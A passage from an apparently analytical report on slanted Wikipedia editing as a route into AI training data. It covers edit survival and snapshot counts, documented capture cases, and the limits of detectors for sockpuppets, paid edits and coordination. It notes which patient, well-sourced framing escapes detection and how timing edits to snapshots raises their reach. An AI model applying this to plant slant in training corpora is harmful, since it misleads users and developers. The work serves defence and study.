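The median delay before correction ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences. Corrections took longer for papers with more academic citations, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge an authoritative source. The number of people who had edited the page made no significant difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that many editors will catch what one misses. An explicit signal did help, as the hazard of correction was 2.34 times as high after an automated program had marked a citation as retracted in the reference list.

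*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying the site's neutrality, reports a similar effect for sources in general: once editors have judged a source unreliable, the median time it remains in articles falls to about a third. Nobody issues a comparable notice for a slanted paragraph. But a knowledgeable reader may notice a slant unaided, whereas someone who reads only the article can't see that a source it cites has been retracted. So although the retraction figures show that a known problem can stay in Wikipedia for years, they don't show how long a slant would last.

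Many of the numbers in this section are old, and Wikipedia has changed since 2006, but there is a little evidence that its response to errors has not changed much. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus (2023) repeated a modest test of how the site corrects false claims and got results surprisingly similar to the original ones.

### How many snapshots hold an edit

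Suppose that Wikipedia publishes two snapshots a month, so that about 365 hours pass between one and the next. If an editor makes a change at a random moment and it lasts for a time $T$, the expected number of snapshots that contain it is

$$E[N] = \frac{E[T]}{\Delta} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between snapshots. The integral is the area under the survival curve, which equals the average lifetime.

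An edit that lasts one hour appears in 1/365 of a snapshot on average. In other words, it has about a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in one. An edit that lasts two years appears in 48. It would take about 17,500 one-hour edits to match it. (Someone who times an edit to a snapshot can beat these odds.)

If 99 of 100 edits last for an hour and one lasts for two years, the median lifetime is an hour, and a researcher could truthfully report that editors removed 99 percent of the edits almost immediately. The 99 short-lived edits would be expected to appear in snapshots about 0.27 times in total, and the remaining edit 48 times, which is more than 99 percent of all expected appearances. For training data, the average lifetime matters much more than the median, and a few long-lived edits can dominate the average.

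A developer who uses any one of the 48 snapshots will get the text. The model doesn't necessarily train on it 48 times, because the developer may use only one snapshot.

### Survival and quality

Text may last because it is good. Many researchers use survival as a measure of quality, reasoning that other editors would have removed poor work. If they are right, most of the edits that reach a corpus are good, and long survival is reassuring.

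Tran and colleagues provide some support for this view. They and two other colleagues judged a sample of edits by hand, without seeing who had made them, and marked as damaging any edit they would want to remove. They marked 35.4 percent of first edits and 27.9 percent of edits by people without an account as damaging. Wikipedia's editors had reverted similar shares in the larger samples, 35.2 and 30.3 percent. On average, then, Wikipedia's editors seem to reject about as much as an independent judge would.

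However, the judges assessed each edit in isolation, using their own knowledge and no outside sources. They looked for edits that were incorrect, sloppy or out of keeping with Wikipedia's style. If ten edits each added a well-written, sourced sentence about the flooded villages, all ten would pass, even if together they gave the villages too much weight.

Text can survive for reasons other than quality, as the retracted papers did for years. The text may be on a page that few editors visit, or its author may watch the page and restore the text when someone removes it. Other editors may also be readier to trust a contributor whose name they recognize. The survival studies can't fully separate these causes, because the record is the same whether editors approved a sentence or never examined it.

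More importantly, slanted text can have most of the qualities that editors reward. Contributors who are skilled at persistent framing write clearly, cite respectable sources and stay polite, so if quality in this sense makes text last, their text should last too. The objection is a good reason not to treat long survival as a sign of manipulation, but it does little to weaken the first premise, which requires only that the edits survive.

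### The survival of slant itself

These studies measure how long words, sentences, citations or whole articles survive, and none measures how long slant survives. Most of the text they track is not slanted, and a slant can remain after editors replace its wording or disappear while the wording stays.

*Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (2018) describes a search of English Wikipedia's history for revisions whose comments mention point of view. From the revisions that changed only one statement, the researchers collected 280,538 statements. Editors had deleted 129,578 of these, reworded 150,359 and moved 601 to another section. This shows that Wikipedia's editors do a lot of work against slant. But the collection contains only statements that somebody objected to, and the researchers did not record how long each one had been in the article before the objection.

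*Mind Your POV* (2018) tracks biased language over time using ten lists of words that tend to signal it. While an article carried a tag warning readers of a neutrality dispute, the trend in biased words changed significantly for nine of the ten lists. Some articles had carried their tags for more than three years, so a slant can remain in dispute long after editors publicly flag it. The study cannot show what happens in articles that nobody tags, where patient contributors would presumably prefer to work.

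Slant also appears to decline across whole subjects. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, bias in English Wikipedia's coverage of US politics fell steadily over the site's first ten years, particularly as editors created more articles and filled gaps. US politics has many readers on both sides who are keen to correct each other. Without that many opposing readers, coverage of an obscure company or a minor dam may not improve in the same way.

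To measure directly how long slant survives, researchers would have to identify slanted passages without waiting for an editor to complain, then follow them until the slant was gone. They can already track words across articles with existing data. Flöck and colleagues used such data to find words that editors had repeatedly deleted and restored, including "Voldemort", which was disputed across a group of pages about Harry Potter. Successful framing would be harder to find, because its words would show few signs of dispute. Researchers would also need a better definition of when slant ends. If someone adds a paragraph about the electricity that the dam supplies, Ana's sentence about the drowned villages may stay exactly as she wrote it while the article as a whole becomes balanced.

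## Cases in which small groups shaped articles

Survival statistics describe ordinary edits, not those of a small group that sets out to slant a subject. Historians, journalists and Wikipedia's own institutions have investigated a few such groups closely. Wikipedia's public logs rarely show whether the people behind the accounts were working together, so investigators have to infer this from other evidence, which varies greatly in quality.

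### Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own volunteers, who write its policies and choose its administrators. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, seldom intervenes. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* summarises the Foundation's 2021 assessment of the Croatian edition. The assessment found that a group of administrators had de facto control of the edition from 2011 to 2020 and systematically produced articles that rewrote history. The administrators appeared to be friends in real life, ideological sympathisers and political allies.

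The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The camp was run by the Ustasha, a Croatian fascist movement that the modern Croatian far right glorifies. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares how different Wikipedia editions described it. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a "concentration and extermination camp". Versions of the Croatian article from 2017 to 2020 called it a "collection and labor camp". They also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and much lower figures from known deniers.

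Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022 to find out how the group had kept control. Five mainly edited the Croatian edition, four the Serbian one and one the English one, and the other five worked across editions. According to the interviews, the group's power came largely from two special roles. Bureaucrats can appoint and remove administrators, and for a time one of the group's leaders was practically the only active bureaucrat. Checkusers can see technical data about accounts, such as IP addresses, which they use to catch sockpuppets. A second leader installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated technical data to defend him. The group also used sockpuppets to win administrator elections, which was easier when its allies were responsible for catching them.

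The administrators could then remove opponents as well as text. One of them blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted additions on LGBT subjects, giving technical faults of language or style as the reason. Any one of these deletions would have looked like routine tidying. The edition had no policy on when administrators could block people, and a proposed one was still under discussion in October 2022, after the group had lost power. As late as June 2021, its page on administrators described no procedure for removing them.

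The logs record the blocks, deletions and changes of wording, but they could not show whether the group had agreed its positions in private. People who were involved at the time say it did so on Discord and Telegram before presenting those positions as the community's view. Their accounts are stronger evidence of coordination than investigators usually have, although they come mostly from the group's critics.

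Editors on the Croatian edition complained for years through requests for comment, which are public discussions open to volunteers from any edition. The Foundation's assessment, as quoted in The Signpost, called the failure of this system "evident" and a sign of significant weakness in Wikipedia's global governance. According to the assessment, the administrators responded to complaints by relativising the facts, pointing to faults elsewhere, and discrediting and bullying the people who complained. By 2020, volunteers had got many of the administrators removed and the worst offenders banned.

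### Why the Serbian edition resisted

Four editions serve speakers of what linguists often treat as a single language with several national standards. Only the Croatian edition was completely taken over. Kharazian and colleagues give the following figures. The editor and reader counts are monthly averages since 2016, and readers are counted by device.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices |
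|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The two editions with the fewest editors, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian, were not captured, so a shortage of editors can't be the whole explanation. Kharazian and colleagues argue that these editions were not worth capturing. The Bosnian edition had a small audience. The Serbo-Croatian edition had few readers for its size, and nationalist stories had little appeal there. One editor described it as a place for "outcasts" from the other three.

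The Serbian edition was as attractive a target as the Croatian one. It had more editors, but by the crude measure of articles per editor, each had more to maintain: about 2,100, compared with about 1,200 in the Croatian edition. The Croatian figure is partly a result of the takeover, since several interviewees said that many editors had left because of the hostility.

According to Kharazian and colleagues, the two editions distributed power differently. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. Another editor remembered a roughly even split between liberals and right-wingers, so neither faction could count on getting its way. The Serbian edition also adopted rules for removing administrators. Only people who had edited recently and had held an account for at least three months could vote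 in administrator elections, which made the elections harder to win with sockpuppets. Wikimedia Serbia, a local non-profit chapter, brought outside attention to the edition.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. There are only two comparable editions, and they differed in several ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. The interviewees also already knew the outcome, and the account of the Serbian edition's open beginnings comes from one of the people responsible for them. Open promotion could have helped an organised group, since any of its members could have become a bureaucrat in two months. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that openness brings risks and suggest that it worked because formal rules accompanied it. The role of administrative power is easier to accept because the interviews show how the group could block people who would otherwise have reverted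 its edits.

### The Holocaust in Poland

The English edition of Wikipedia is far too large for a small group to take over, but Grabowski and Klein (2023), in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, argue that a handful of editors distorted its coverage of the Holocaust. They say these editors spent about a decade promoting a version of history favoured by right-wing Polish nationalists, in which Polish antisemitism was marginal, a great many Poles rescued Jews, and Jews bore some of the blame for their own persecution.

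Grabowski and Klein examined 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboards and other internal pages, and interviewed editors. They name eleven accounts that together had written 67 percent of "History of the Jews in Poland" and 70 percent of "Naliboki", a much smaller article. These percentages are based on character counts from the page histories, so they are hard to dispute. But they include citations as well as prose, and they don't measure the quality of what the accounts wrote. The list also includes accounts from different periods. Wikipedia had blocked one in 2011, and another made its last edit in October 2019.

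Grabowski and Klein compare the content with historical research to show that it was slanted. Some of it was false. In 2004, one of the eleven created an article that described gas chambers in a Warsaw railway tunnel and 200,000 deaths. A later version claimed that the Germans had killed 200,000 non-Jewish Poles in a giant gas chamber at a camp in the city. The story remained for about fifteen years, until two other editors removed it in 2019.

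Other passages are closer to the framing this report is about. The article on collaboration with the Axis powers stated that the Polish underground's courts investigated 17,000 Poles for collaborating with the Germans and sentenced about 3,500 to death. It then mentioned the collaborators who blackmailed Jews and the Poles hiding them. Grabowski and Klein write that the underground executed no more than seven of these blackmailers, out of thousands, but a reader would naturally conclude that it punished them severely. Their complaint is about what the two sentences imply together, so an editor who checked each one separately could miss it.

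The same article said that many officials and police officers "reluctantly followed German orders" while others secretly worked for the resistance. Grabowski and Klein object that this omits those who served the Germans enthusiastically.

The page histories also complicate their case against the group. The article on Poles who rescued Jews said that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for doing so. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number at about 800, and historians have since lowered it. But Grabowski and Klein's own footnotes show that an unregistered user added the sentence in 2009. The estimate behind it came from the person who created the article in 2008, who is not one of the eleven either. The group could be responsible for errors like this only by protecting them from correction. That is harder to prove because it requires evidence about who resisted corrections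 and why, much of which is in the talk pages.

Several of the accused editors have rejected the essay, objecting in particular that it relied on the account of an old opponent whom Wikipedia had banned. But Nathan TeBlunthuis, who reviewed it for The Signpost, accepted that English Wikipedia had been presenting systematically misleading information and called the essay's demonstration of this an important contribution.

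The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that settles the worst disputes on English Wikipedia, opened a case in response to the essay and announced its decision in May 2023. The committee considered only how editors had behaved and took no position on the history, as Bri (2023) explains in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*. Klein criticised the policy of not ruling on content. The committee could hardly have done so without judging the history itself, but as a result its decision neither confirms nor refutes the charge of distortion.

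The committee barred three editors from the subject but banned nobody from Wikipedia. All three could appeal after a year. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, two of the three faced accusations of skewing the history. The third had tried to correct it and was penalised for incivility. Only one of the three was among the eleven that Grabowski and Klein had named.

While the case was open, the committee found that one of the eleven accounts was a sockpuppet of another, the one Wikipedia had blocked in 2011. The eleven accounts therefore belonged to at most ten people. This is the clearest evidence of hidden conduct in the case, but it does not show that those people were working to a plan.

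The most interesting part of the ruling for persistent framing is a new rule about sources. If someone removes a source from an article in this area, nobody may restore it without first getting agreement, unless it is a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution. Weakly sourced material therefore loses the usual advantage of long-standing text as soon as one editor objects. But the rule would not have helped with the passage about the underground courts if its sentences had cited good scholarship.

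### Articles on Israel and the Palestinians

Each side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict accuses the other of manipulating Wikipedia. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, alleged in 2025 that at least 30 editors were working together to slant articles against Israel. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that the ADL's data did not support its conclusions. *Wikipedia as Infrastructure for Knowledge Poisoning* (Lir, 2026), written for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, alleges that a coordinated network of about 100 editors chooses sources hostile to Israel, leaves out context and portrays the country's existence as an injustice.

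Lir's main example is the account Iskandar323, which made over 25,900 edits to articles in nearly twelve years, or about six a day, and a similar number to talk pages. Wikipedia banned the account permanently in February 2026. Anyone can check the edits and the ban in the logs, but Lir infers the network's existence from similar wording, support for each other in discussions and votes, and repeated work on the same disputes.

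People who share an opinion and an interest would leave much of the same evidence without ever speaking to each other. Suppose two editors each work on 500 articles. If they picked them independently from all 7 million in the English edition, the expected number in common would be

$$\frac{500 \times 500}{7{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.04$$

so an overlap of 125 would look like proof of a plan. But if both edit only about the conflict, and there are 2,000 articles on it (an invented figure), the expected overlap is 500 × 500 / 2,000, which is exactly 125. Agreement in votes raises the same difficulty, because two strangers with the same politics will usually vote the same way. A useful test would compare the alleged network with editors who are equally active on the subject and whom nobody accuses, including those on the other side. Lir's article contains no such comparison.

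Another of Lir's examples seems to be evidence against a coordinated campaign. A photograph of destruction in Gaza won the Picture of the Year 2025 competition on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images. Lir calls for an investigation because the number of votes in the final round nearly doubled in a year, from 7,403 to 13,979, while the number of voters rose only from 2,837 to 3,509. Each voter could choose up to five pictures, and the average number chosen rose from 2.6 to 4.0. If campaigners had recruited people to support one photograph, many of the recruits would presumably have voted only for that one, which would have lowered the average.

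Lir has better evidence that people with minority views give up. In interviews, 19 experienced Jewish editors said they joined enthusiastically but met constant opposition and complaints when they edited articles about Israel. Some left the subject or the site. All 19 come from one side of the dispute, so the interviews can't show whether editors on the other side have similar experiences. Their accounts still resemble the Croatian case, where hostility drove people out and made the remaining group more dominant. A majority can wear down a minority in this way without coordinating.

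Criticism of the content has also come from inside Wikipedia. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, one of its founders, objected that the opening of the article "Gaza Genocide" stated in Wikipedia's own voice the disputed claim that Israel was committing genocide. Other editors strongly disagreed, and some formally proposed barring Wales from the subject. Whoever was right, people had noticed the framing. Hundreds of people argue over such articles in public, whereas persistent framing works best in articles that nobody is checking.

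In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee barred editors on both sides of the conflict from editing on the subject. Lir accepts that public criticism has led to stronger enforcement, including bans for several prominent editors and new restrictions on sensitive topics, but considers these measures too limited. Like the Polish ruling, they show that particular people broke conduct rules, but not that a network of 30 or 100 editors exists or that the articles are biased in either direction.

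*Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech for Palestine, makes the opposite accusation. It alleges a twenty-year campaign in which the ADL, the Heritage Foundation and others try to expose and intimidate editors and put outside pressure on the Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation. Its diagram of the campaign mixes documented relationships with "plans, intended or inferred effects", which it marks with dashed lines. Some of the pressure is public. Lir, who approves of it, lists a letter from Senator Ted Cruz, an investigation by members of the House of Representatives and a suggestion by a US attorney that the Foundation could lose its tax-exempt status.

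Both sides also make claims about AI. Tech for Palestine presents its subject as a struggle over what AI learns, and Lir calls AI systems "force multipliers" for Wikipedia's biases. Lir bases this claim on Wikipedia's convenience and wide use as a source, and reports no experiment on a model. The claim may be right, but it needs evidence that the edits change a model's answers.

### A public relations firm and its clients

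In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that the London firm Portland Communications had arranged changes to its clients' Wikipedia pages. According to the Bureau's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, the firm hired middlemen who did not disclose the work. This broke both Wikipedia's terms and the public relations industry's code of conduct. The clients included the state of Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and a billion-dollar philanthropy project.

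Suspicious editing on some of the pages prompted the investigation, according to The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026). One of the pages was about AGRA, an organisation that promotes a "green revolution" in African farming with backing from the Gates Foundation. Editors undid the changes there only after the Bureau published its story.

In this case, unlike the other three, the people involved had a commercial relationship. If the Bureau is right about the payments, they are direct evidence of cooperation, which would otherwise have to be inferred from how the accounts behaved. An edit log could not have revealed the payments, because undisclosed paid edits look the same as volunteer edits there.

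People have drawn opposite conclusions from the story. Elon Musk reposted a claim that it exposed Wikipedia as "corrupt to its core". The Bureau called this a complete distortion and said its reporting had shown how hard it is to make paid edits that break the rules. But Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, notes in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that although blatant changes are easy to identify, small ones make a narrative credible because people hardly notice them.

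The Bureau and Fittarelli could both be right. Most paid edits may fail, which would make the work slow and expensive. The few that succeed may stay in place until a journalist looks into them. A client with enough money could accept a high failure rate.

### Conditions that favour capture

These cases suggest that the number of editors matters less than how many of them are willing and able to object. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed someone who had led a volunteer project against climate change denial on Wikipedia. This volunteer thought that the site's defences against disinformation were very good but needed many editors, whom small editions and obscure articles on the English edition often lack. The eleven accounts in the Polish case could write 70 percent of "Naliboki" partly because few other people wanted to work on it.

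Even fewer people can object to a claim when doing so takes specialist knowledge. The article on Poles who rescued Jews put the number of non-Jewish Poles killed in the war at 3 million. Grabowski and Klein trace this figure to 1946, when the head of Poland's security apparatus invented it so that Polish losses would match Jewish ones. Recent estimates are closer to 2 million. An ordinary volunteer would be unlikely to know this, and much of the research Grabowski and Klein cite is in Polish. An editor who couldn't read Polish would have had to trust someone else's reading of it, quite possibly that of the editors who wrote the article.

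Language can protect a slant in the Croatian case too, since volunteers from other editions often cannot read the articles. But some slants are easier to expose because readers can compare editions in different languages. Anyone who compared the opening of the Jasenovac article in five languages could see that one was different. Readers cannot make this comparison for an obscure subject that only one edition covers.

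Control of administrative powers, which lets a group decide whether complaints against it succeed, was decisive only in the Croatian case. In the Polish and Israeli-Palestinian disputes, the accused editors could argue, revert and outlast their opponents, but a body outside the group could still bar them from the subject. A small group without administrative powers can shape articles for years, but a single successful complaint can stop it.

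The Israeli-Palestinian articles meet these conditions least well, because they have many watchful editors, many English-language sources and a committee that has intervened repeatedly. Slanting a famous and disputed subject takes more people, and they are more likely to be noticed. That may be why critics describe much larger groups there than in the Polish case.

These cases are all attempts that somebody found worth writing about. When a volunteer reverts a press officer's edits within an hour, the failure leaves two lines in the page history and no journalist reports it. The published record would look much the same whether four in five groups had succeeded or four in a thousand. Kharazian and colleagues do better than most by including an edition that resisted. They also mention public reports of similar problems in the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, bringing the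 total to five editions out of more than 300. The Azerbaijani reports describe abusive blocks, sockpuppets, private decision-making on WhatsApp and Facebook, and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. Some small editions may have worse problems that no outsider has examined.

The selection of known cases also leaves out successes, probably including the most relevant ones. The Croatian administrators blocked their critics, the Polish dispute included an invented gas chamber and a sockpuppet, and Portland concealed its clients. In each case, investigators could identify a falsehood or a broken rule. They would have found much less if a few polite people had cited good sources and followed every rule. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians come closest to that description, and their work is well documented mainly because people connected with the group studied it and published the results.

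## How well manipulation can be detected

Wikipedia's volunteers have software to help them find and remove manipulation, and researchers have built more. Different programs look for damaging edits, accounts with a common owner, articles that somebody secretly paid for, or sentences that take sides. A patient group can slant a subject without doing obvious damage, using multiple accounts per person or taking money, so these programs would catch only some persistent framing.

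Most of the programs are classifiers. Researchers train a classifier on examples that people have already labeled, say as good or bad edits. It measures features of each example, such as its length, and learns which features go with which label. It can then score new examples and flag those that score above a threshold its users choose.

A classifier's recall is the share of bad examples it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. AUROC is the chance that it scores a random bad example higher than a random good one, so guessing gives 50 percent and perfect sorting gives 100 percent.

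### Damaging edits

The Wikimedia Foundation's revert-risk models estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit. The multilingual model covers 47 languages and combines the output of language models run on the text with other features of the edit. It performs better than ORES, the Foundation's older system.

A wiki can connect a revert-risk model to Automoderator, a program that automatically reverts high-scoring edits. Administrators who choose the multilingual model can set the threshold anywhere from 0.85 to 1, according to a notice on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker. The notice recommends starting high, such as at 0.99, and lowering the threshold after checking how many good edits the program reverts. At 0.99, Automoderator should remove a page of insults but is unlikely to remove a footnoted sentence about flooded villages.

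Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the labels are past reverts. The model learns to predict what editors have objected to, which is not quite the same as what was wrong with the article. If nobody reverted the slanted sentences in the dam article, they count as good edits in the training data.

*Graph-Linguistic Fusion (2025)* describes a similar model for Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia. The paper warns against relying too heavily on automated detection and says the model may perform worse in underrepresented languages. If the Wikipedia models have the same weakness, they will perform worst in some of the small editions that have the fewest people to check edits by hand.

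### Linked accounts

Wikipedia's editors identify sockpuppets mainly by presenting evidence that several accounts belong to one person, which an administrator then considers. A checkuser may also compare the accounts' technical data. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tried to automate part of this process using 23,610 past investigations, of which 13,549 had enough edits to use.

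Each investigation had its own classifier, which was first trained on the account with the most edits in the group, called the "puppetmaster" in the study. The classifier then had to distinguish edits by the group's other accounts from edits that unconnected people had made to the same articles in the same period. Its only features were the article's title and the short message in which an editor describes a change.

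A single investigation offers few examples, so Raszewski and De Kock used meta-learning, which prepares a model to learn quickly. Their procedure starts with a model whose parameters are $\theta$, trains a copy of it on one investigation to get $\theta'$, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\theta' - \theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the original moves a fifth of the way each time. Training used 12,194 investigations, and testing used the other 1,355. AUROC was 79 percent, compared with 68 percent for the same classifier without meta-learning. Precision was 69 percent and recall was 71 percent. About a quarter of all edits had no message, so even a classifier that read messages perfectly would have reached an AUROC of only 97 percent.

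Earlier researchers reported better scores on some measures, but they trained their classifiers on a mixture of accounts from each group. This gives the classifier examples of how the puppetmaster behaves on another account, which investigators would not have at the start of a real case. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their system cannot replace human investigations, though it could supply extra evidence or suggest accounts for people to examine.

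Even a much better sockpuppet detector would miss many groups, because it looks for one person running several accounts. If six friends each use one account to slant the coverage of dams, there are no sockpuppets to detect. The same may be true of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians.

### Undisclosed paid editing

In 2020 four researchers at Boise State University built a classifier for articles by undisclosed paid editors, described in Bayer (2020), *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020*. They started with 1,006 paid accounts that Wikipedia's volunteers had exposed in 23 sockpuppet investigations, and added 98 that people had identified by hand. For comparison, they used articles from March 2019 by accounts with fewer than 200 edits, after checking that the creators did not seem to be paid.

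The classifier used simple features, such as the number of categories an article had, the average time between an account's edits, and the share of those edits that were very small. With article and account features combined, it reached an AUROC of 98.3 percent. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 91.3 percent.

These high scores may not carry over to new articles. In a comment on Bayer's article, an editor who had put together the dataset recalled that an earlier version of the classifier had labelled half of the articles in a new batch as paid work, which was "clearly not much help in practice". The published version may have been better, although the editor remembered the earlier scores as similar. Bayer suggests that the known accounts might not be representative of paid editing in general, in which case the classifier may have learned the habits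 of a few particular firms.

The same group later built neural networks that read an account's edits in sequence and identified paid accounts with an AUROC of 93 percent, again using past cases. Another commenter, who had also contributed data, thought such tools could be useful even if the most professional firms adapted to them. Most paid editing is less sophisticated, and filtering it out would leave volunteers more time for the difficult cases.

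### Slanted wording

Editors often write in an edit's message that they are fixing a neutrality problem, and researchers can use these messages to label slanted wording. The 280,538 disputed statements described earlier came from such messages. The Wiki Neutrality Corpus, a 2020 dataset, pairs sentences from before and after editors made them more neutral. *WETBench (2025)* extends it to Portuguese and Vietnamese and adds pairs of whole paragraphs in English.

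A classifier trained on pairs of sentences learns which words editors tend to replace. It might learn to flag "notorious", but it would miss most of the slant in the article about Tarnbeck, the fictional kettle company.

| Slant in the Tarnbeck article | What a detector would have to compare |
|---|---|
| "Fire risk" instead of "faulty switch" | The wording with that of other sources |
| The recall in the first sentence | The order of the article with that of other accounts |
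| The local newspaper but not the trade journal | The sources cited with those available |
| No mention of free replacements | The article with facts it leaves out |
| The same sentence in five articles | The articles with one another |

A large language model could in principle make these comparisons, since it can read an article together with its sources and Wikipedia's rules. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide? (2026)* tests AI agents, models that can browse and take actions, on some related problems. In one task, an account with ties to a drug company has reworded an article to describe a sourced antitrust fine as a "negotiated agreement". In another, three accounts revise the same safety-critical article in a short period. In a third, an automatic system has flagged an accurate, well-sourced edit about a cartel, and the agent should leave the edit in place.

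Wikipedia produced the clearest examples of any subject in the test of a failure that the researchers call "collapse under contradiction". They attribute this to the article, the editor and the citation all looking sound, while the decisive evidence is in page histories and other articles. These tasks do contain decisive evidence, but if an honest volunteer with no hidden employer gave the recall too much space, the agent would have to judge the balance of the whole literature on Tarnbeck.

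### One account in a thousand

The test sets make detection look easier than it would be on Wikipedia as a whole because they contain so many examples of manipulation. About 34 percent of the edits in Raszewski and De Kock's test came from sockpuppets. The proportion of Wikipedia accounts that belong to hidden groups is unknown but presumably tiny.

Suppose that it is 1 in 1,000, and that a detector flags 90 percent of those accounts and 5 percent of all others. Among 100,000 accounts, 100 belong to hidden groups, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent accounts. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged accounts, or 1.8 percent, are guilty. In general, if $\pi$ is the proportion of guilty accounts, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the rate of false alarms,

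$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

To make half of the flagged accounts guilty, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent.

The scores that Raszewski and De Kock report imply that their classifier wrongly flags roughly 16 to 19 percent of non-sockpuppet edits. If 1 edit in 1,000 came from a sockpuppet, only about 0.4 percent of the edits it flagged would be by sockpuppets, compared with 69 percent in their evaluation.

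Investigators can improve these odds by starting with a narrower set of accounts. If 1 in 20 accounts on a disputed article belongs to a hidden group, almost half of the accounts flagged by the original detector will be members of that group. Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations benefit from this because they start with particular accounts that are already under suspicion.

A second test that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes would leave 81 guilty accounts and about 250 innocent ones flagged, raising precision to 24 percent. But such tests often make the same mistakes. If both react to a strong interest in dams, an innocent engineer flagged by the first will probably be flagged by the second too.

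### Coordination and coincidence

A pattern across a whole group might be easier to detect than anything about its individual members. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculate how large and how closely synchronised a group must be before any method can detect it. They use data from 26 known influence campaigns on social media and samples of ordinary accounts.

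When two accounts share the same link or use the same hashtag, Iannucci and colleagues calculate a p-value, the chance that independent accounts would act at least as close together in time. They convert it into a score, $-\ln p - 1$, which averages 0 for independent pairs. The average for pairs within the coordinated group is the signal strength, $\mu$. For a group of $k$ accounts among $n$, they derive two approximate boundaries:

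$$\mu_1 = \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\ \frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{k^2}\right\}, \qquad \mu_2 = \min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1},\ \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}\right\}$$

If the signal is weaker than $\mu_1$, no test is reliable, however much computing power investigators have. If it is stronger than $\mu_2$, fast tests work. Between these thresholds, investigators might have to check every possible group, and there are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 accounts from 10,000.

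For 10 accounts among 10,000, the boundaries are about 1.2 and 11. For 100 accounts, they fall to 0.3 and 1.0. A signal of 11 is very strong, with a typical p-value of about 1 in 180,000. A small group is therefore much harder to find than a large one that behaves the same way.

The strength of the signal also depends on what investigators count as coincidence. If they assume that each account acts at random times during its active period, the campaigns have an average signal of 2.6. If they allow for each account's daily routine, the average drops to 0.7. Ten accounts among 10,000 would be hard to detect with a signal of 2.6 and undetectable with 0.7.

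Iannucci and colleagues conclude that a dense cluster is not evidence of coordination. After allowing for daily routines, they identified 51 datasets in which coordination should be undetectable according to the theory. One of their search methods still found a significantly dense cluster in 47 of them, but these clusters had almost no overlap with the real campaigns (the median was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1). This further weakens the claim that about 100 editors are working together on articles about Israel.

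Combining several kinds of evidence can improve detection. In theory, four independent kinds of equal strength would halve both boundaries, but the gain was smaller in practice because most pairs of accounts shared only one or two kinds of activity. Tests of timing would also be harder on Wikipedia, because persistent framing develops over months or years and contributors have little reason to act within minutes of each other.

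### The 86 banned editors

*Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a study by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and the research company CASM Technology, tried to characterise manipulation of Wikipedia's coverage of the war between Russia and Ukraine. It began with the English article on the war, which 1,766 users had edited by March 2022. Wikipedia had blocked 89 of them, including three malfunctioning bots, which left 86 editors to study. Wikipedia had blocked 41 of the 86 over suspected sockpuppetry or after a checkuser investigation.

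The 86 had made 681 edits to the article, 8.6 percent of the total. Analysts checked every website the edits linked to and found that 22 edits linked to state-sponsored or state-affiliated outlets. They judged that 16 of the 22 contained narratives consistent with Kremlin information warfare. Some changed the wording so that pro-Western accounts seemed less objective and pro-Kremlin accounts seemed more objective. Others added Kremlin statements or changed the historical background.

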